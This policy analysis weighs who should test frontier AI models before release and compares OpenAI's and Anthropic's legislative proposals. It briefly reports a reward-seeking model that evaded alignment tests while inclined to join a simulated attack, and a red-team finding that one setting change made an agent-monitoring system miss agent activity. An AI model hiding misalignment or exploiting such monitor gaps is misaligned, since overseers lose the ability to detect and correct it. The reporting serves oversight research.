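A developer knows its own model better than anyone else, but it also makes money by releasing it. The alternatives are government testers, government-licensed private organizations, and outside evaluators who work inside the company. For the most capable models, a government tester is probably the best choice, because only about five companies build them and the tester wouldn't depend on those companies for its income. The United States has such a body, but it is too small to test every frontier model thoroughly. Lawmakers also have to decide what should happen after a bad result, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given them very different answers.

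### Four kinds of tester

The column on licensed organizations describes proposals, because the federal government doesn't license AI assessors yet.

| | The developer | A government body | Licensed private organizations | Evaluators inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete | Whatever a law or agreement provides, plus classified information | Company systems and records; classified information is harder to get | Roughly an employee's |
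| Independence | None | From the company, but not from the White House | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Depends on the terms they agree with the company |
| Expertise | Deepest on the model itself | Strong on weapons and intelligence, short of AI specialists | Could recruit from AI companies and insurers | High, but few organizations qualify |
| Speed | Fastest | Slow if it lacks staff | Probably faster than an agency | Can work while training continues |
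| Who pays | The developer | Taxpayers | Usually the developer | Unsettled; the developer at least gives staff time |

A developer can miss a problem even when it is looking for one. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason for independent checks. Anthropic itself disclosed the model, but outsiders have to rely on a company's willingness to disclose such failures.

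*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, gives CAISI's budget as $15 million. Sexton considers that too little to assess models reliably and wants at least $100 million a year. No newer budget figure seems to be public. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

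A larger budget for CAISI would go mostly to people. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) explains that testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. The expensive parts are specialists, whom AI companies can pay more, and secure computers for classified work. Nearly everyone with the right experience got it at a frontier developer, so CAISI would have to hire from the companies it tests and expect some of its staff to go back. Khan therefore wants conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before testers can move to a developer.

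The government could avoid much of this hiring if private organizations assessed the models. King expects former AI engineers, insurance veterans and staff from the world's AI safety institutes to found these organizations. He argues that competition would maintain their quality, because no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive assessor. But a developer may well want a lenient one, and the main safeguard King describes is that the Commerce Department could revoke an assessor's license for biased or shoddy work.

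In June, Anthropic also proposed that an agency rate evaluators and assign them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping," and that evaluators have no financial ties to the companies they examine, The Decoder reported. Yet Anthropic's October draft would have let companies pay their evaluators. Either Anthropic had softened its position or it had never counted the fee as a financial tie.

Khan questions whether a private testing industry is necessary. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to check themselves. But there are only about five frontier developers, and government testers might start sooner and be harder to capture than private ones. She accepts that a mix of public and private testers could make sense as the number of model versions grows.

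### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside testers of frontier models have worked through a programming interface, which lets them see how a model answers but not how the company uses or supervises it. In an embedded assessment, testers get access to internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working on site at the company, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already do.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitoring missed it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester with access only to the public interface would almost certainly not have found it.

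The six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach was more limited. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both companies' chief executives have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with some.

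Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle beforehand.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do the evaluators examine? | Monitoring of AI agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; the models' alignment | All of these, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all of them, with the access of an employee doing similar work |
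| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed time, a flexible time, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after an event; unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on them in advance |
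| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about a serious problem? | No fixed person; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; the government | The senior employee, then the board; later also the government, if others fail to act |

The developer could black out sensitive passages of a report, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and would say if a missing passage affected their conclusions.

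None of the options lets an evaluator stop a release. At most, the evaluator can alert the government, which would need its own power to block the release. The evaluator's lack of a veto may be a strength, because embedded evaluators learn a lot from talking with engineers, who might speak less freely to someone who could halt their project.

Embedded assessments also carry legal risks. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI evaluator's notes could end up in court the same way. While assessments are voluntary, a company that allows them takes this risk and a more secretive rival avoids it, which is a good argument for requiring them of every large developer. But there would quickly be too few evaluators to meet such a requirement, and organizations that sent staff to work inside the companies would have fewer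 people to test models before release.

### If the tester runs out of time

OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal legislation, the subject of Khan's commentary, would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. A law that sets a deadline for testing also has to say what happens when the tester misses it. Under OpenAI's plan, if CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

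Khan says the plan's soundness depends mainly on this default, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests either funding CAISI according to the number of models it has to test or giving it a limited extension when it runs late.

Suppose a testing body has two teams, each team needs 30 days per model, and the legal limit is 45 days. Five developers submit models on the same day. The teams finish two models by day 30, two more by day 60 and the last by day 90.

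| Rule when time runs out | Models released without a finished test | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Release after 45 days | 3 | 45 days |
| One extension of 15 days, then release | 1 | 60 days |
| Wait until the test is done | 0 | 90 days |

A third team would let the body finish all five by day 60, so one more team and a short extension would together solve the problem in this example. Real submissions wouldn't all arrive on one day, but competing companies often release models within weeks of each other.

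The default also affects how developers and officials behave. If an untested model can go on sale after 45 days, a developer gains by handing over its documents slowly. If the model has to wait for testing, officials who dislike a company can block the release by doing nothing, without giving a reason that a court could review. A sensible compromise would start the 45 days when the tester has everything it needs, allow one extension, and make the tester publish whatever it has finished by the deadline.

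### The case for a power to block

OpenAI's June plan would rely on publicity to discipline developers before a release and on liability to do so afterwards. Khan thinks this is workable for most of the plan but weakest for catastrophes, because a court judgment cannot undo an attack with a biological weapon. Publishing a warning alongside a dangerous model doesn't stop anyone from using it either.

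Sexton wants models that fail their review to be kept off the market. He argues that the temporary removal of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that the government already has something like a veto, and that officials used it without a systematic evaluation. If he is right, Congress would be regulating an existing power rather than creating a new one.

In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked the Senate for safety standards set by government rather than companies. They also asked for independent examinations of models before companies use them internally or release them.

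This case is weakest on the science. Tests can't show that a model is safe, so an official who blocks one will often be making a judgment that other experts dispute. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, concedes that such disputes look unavoidable. He still supports the power to block releases because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products in the public interest. His argument is persuasive for large, irreversible harms but much less so for ordinary ones like spam, where a mistaken block could easily do more damage than the harm it was meant to prevent.

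### Delay and foreign competition

Blocking a model also keeps it from people who would use it well, including those who defend computer systems. Sexton acknowledges that regulators can be slow and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a review ended. But one slow approval doesn't show how many harmful products the same caution kept off the market.

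Sexton proposes giving defenders of critical infrastructure the model first and putting a time limit on any decision to block it. OpenAI has described a "defenders window," a limited period in which AI can help protect important systems before strong attack tools become widespread. Critics of blocking can point out that every week of delay shortens this period, while supporters can point out that releasing a powerful hacking model to everyone may end it at once. Early access for defenders answers much of the objection to blocking in cybersecurity, but it would do little for a hospital or small company that wanted the model for something else.

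Critics also worry that if a release were blocked, customers would turn to foreign models, or to open-weight models that no regulator can recall. Blocking a release achieves little if people can download an equally capable model elsewhere. It is most useful when no comparable model is available, and only until another developer releases one.

People disagree about how long that would be. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can hold China back in other ways, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and he sees this as a reason to seek an agreement with China. Blocking individual releases in the United States could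 at best provide some of the time needed.

### Political misuse and regulatory capture

A president who can stop a model's release could use that power to punish a company. Sexton contrasts the order against Fable 5 with the treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he thinks had similar abilities, and asks whether officials would have responded the same way to a flaw in GPT-5.5. Having private organizations run the tests wouldn't remove this danger if a cabinet secretary still made the final decision, as the FRONTIER Act provides.

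The usual reply is that a statute can limit officials. Amodei asks for a defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." A statute would make abuse easier to detect and challenge, though a vague standard like "unacceptable risk" would still leave officials wide discretion. A court can more easily check whether the agency followed its procedure than whether a model is dangerous.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," a term that can mean large companies using rules to keep out smaller rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

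OpenAI answers the charge by saying that the rules should cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories." High thresholds protect most startups, but Khan points out that audits and evaluations would still impose costs on a startup about to become a frontier developer. OpenAI's plan doesn't settle where the threshold lies or who pays.

The worry about capture is better founded when it means that regulators come to depend on the companies they regulate. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with developers and rely partly on their measurements. Whoever designs the test for a dangerous ability largely decides which models count as dangerous. In response, Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. Testing by the developers alone would give them even more control, so the risk of dependence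 is not a reason to prefer it.

### Trade secrets and free speech

Outside testers might see training methods that would be valuable to a competitor, and embedded evaluators could overhear more. Companies can limit the risk by making testers use company computers, keeping them away from unrelated work and checking what they take out of the building. They can also temporarily bar testers from joining a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States already must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues note that a company's own engineers can sometimes move straight to a rival, so a tester under these rules may be less of a risk than an employee.

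A company could also object that a duty to publish risk assessments violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. That argument succeeded in 2024, when a federal appeals court in *NetChoice v. Bonta* refused to let California enforce a rule that made online businesses report how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court thought the rule was probably unconstitutional because it required companies to give opinions on a disputed subject.

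Courts are more tolerant of rules that require companies to disclose plain facts about a product. A score on a hacking test is close to a plain fact, while a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to an opinion. A government tester could avoid much of this legal problem by writing the report itself, because the company would then have to provide access to the model without having to judge its risk.

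A developer could challenge a blocked release on constitutional grounds, arguing that a model's weights are speech and that a ban on publishing them is censorship in advance, which American courts rarely allow. This argument would be stronger for downloadable weights than for a paid service, and no court seems to have ruled on it for a frontier model.

### What OpenAI wants

On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for common testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents, with duties that depend on what a model can do. Lehane also wanted to require developers to monitor models for misaligned behavior. OpenAI said the recent jump in AI capabilities had led it to support some state bills it had not endorsed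 before.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI also wanted mandatory alignment tests before deployment. Lehane mentions such a test only as a step OpenAI had introduced for its model Astra, before wider use inside the company. Lehane calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but doesn't ask for the government to have the power to block a release. Lehane refers readers to the June plan, which rules out that power.

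On November 30, OpenAI went further in one respect when *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new threshold. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, observes that the essay gives the government no role and includes no means of enforcement. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies keep to such limits, and OpenAI did disclose that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But without an enforcer, each company would decide for itself whether its safeguards were good enough.

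### What Amodei proposes

Anthropic has asked for a power to block since June, when Amodei also wrote that President Trump's executive order should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay, which appeared on the same day as OpenAI's, proposes a law with five elements:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks each time they started training it or using it internally.
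- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models.
- Embedded evaluators would check that safety practices work as companies describe them.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help develop the next one, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
- A qualified agency could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

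The government could stop internal training as well as a release if the risk was unacceptable. Parekh describes this power as close to a "license to train." Unacceptable risk is also a much lower threshold than the imminent danger that Anthropic's own October draft required. Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules in most areas, while OpenAI's June plan would override state laws on the same risks.

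The waiting period would not itself delay a release. If Marlow, the imaginary large developer, finished training its model Osprey on March 1 and the wait began that day, Marlow could not use Osprey to help build its successor until between April 30 and May 30. It could still sell Osprey from May 1. The wait is meant to keep AI from improving AI faster than people can check the results, and it would give evaluators those weeks to look for problems the next model might inherit.

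Lifland's group estimates that a wait of this length, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland wants a longer wait, and he would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds.

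Anthropic is already trying a shorter version. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to make future ones more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also postponed a training run by six weeks, though Lifland's group expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues.

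Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics say they do too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the most dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would total 84 days.
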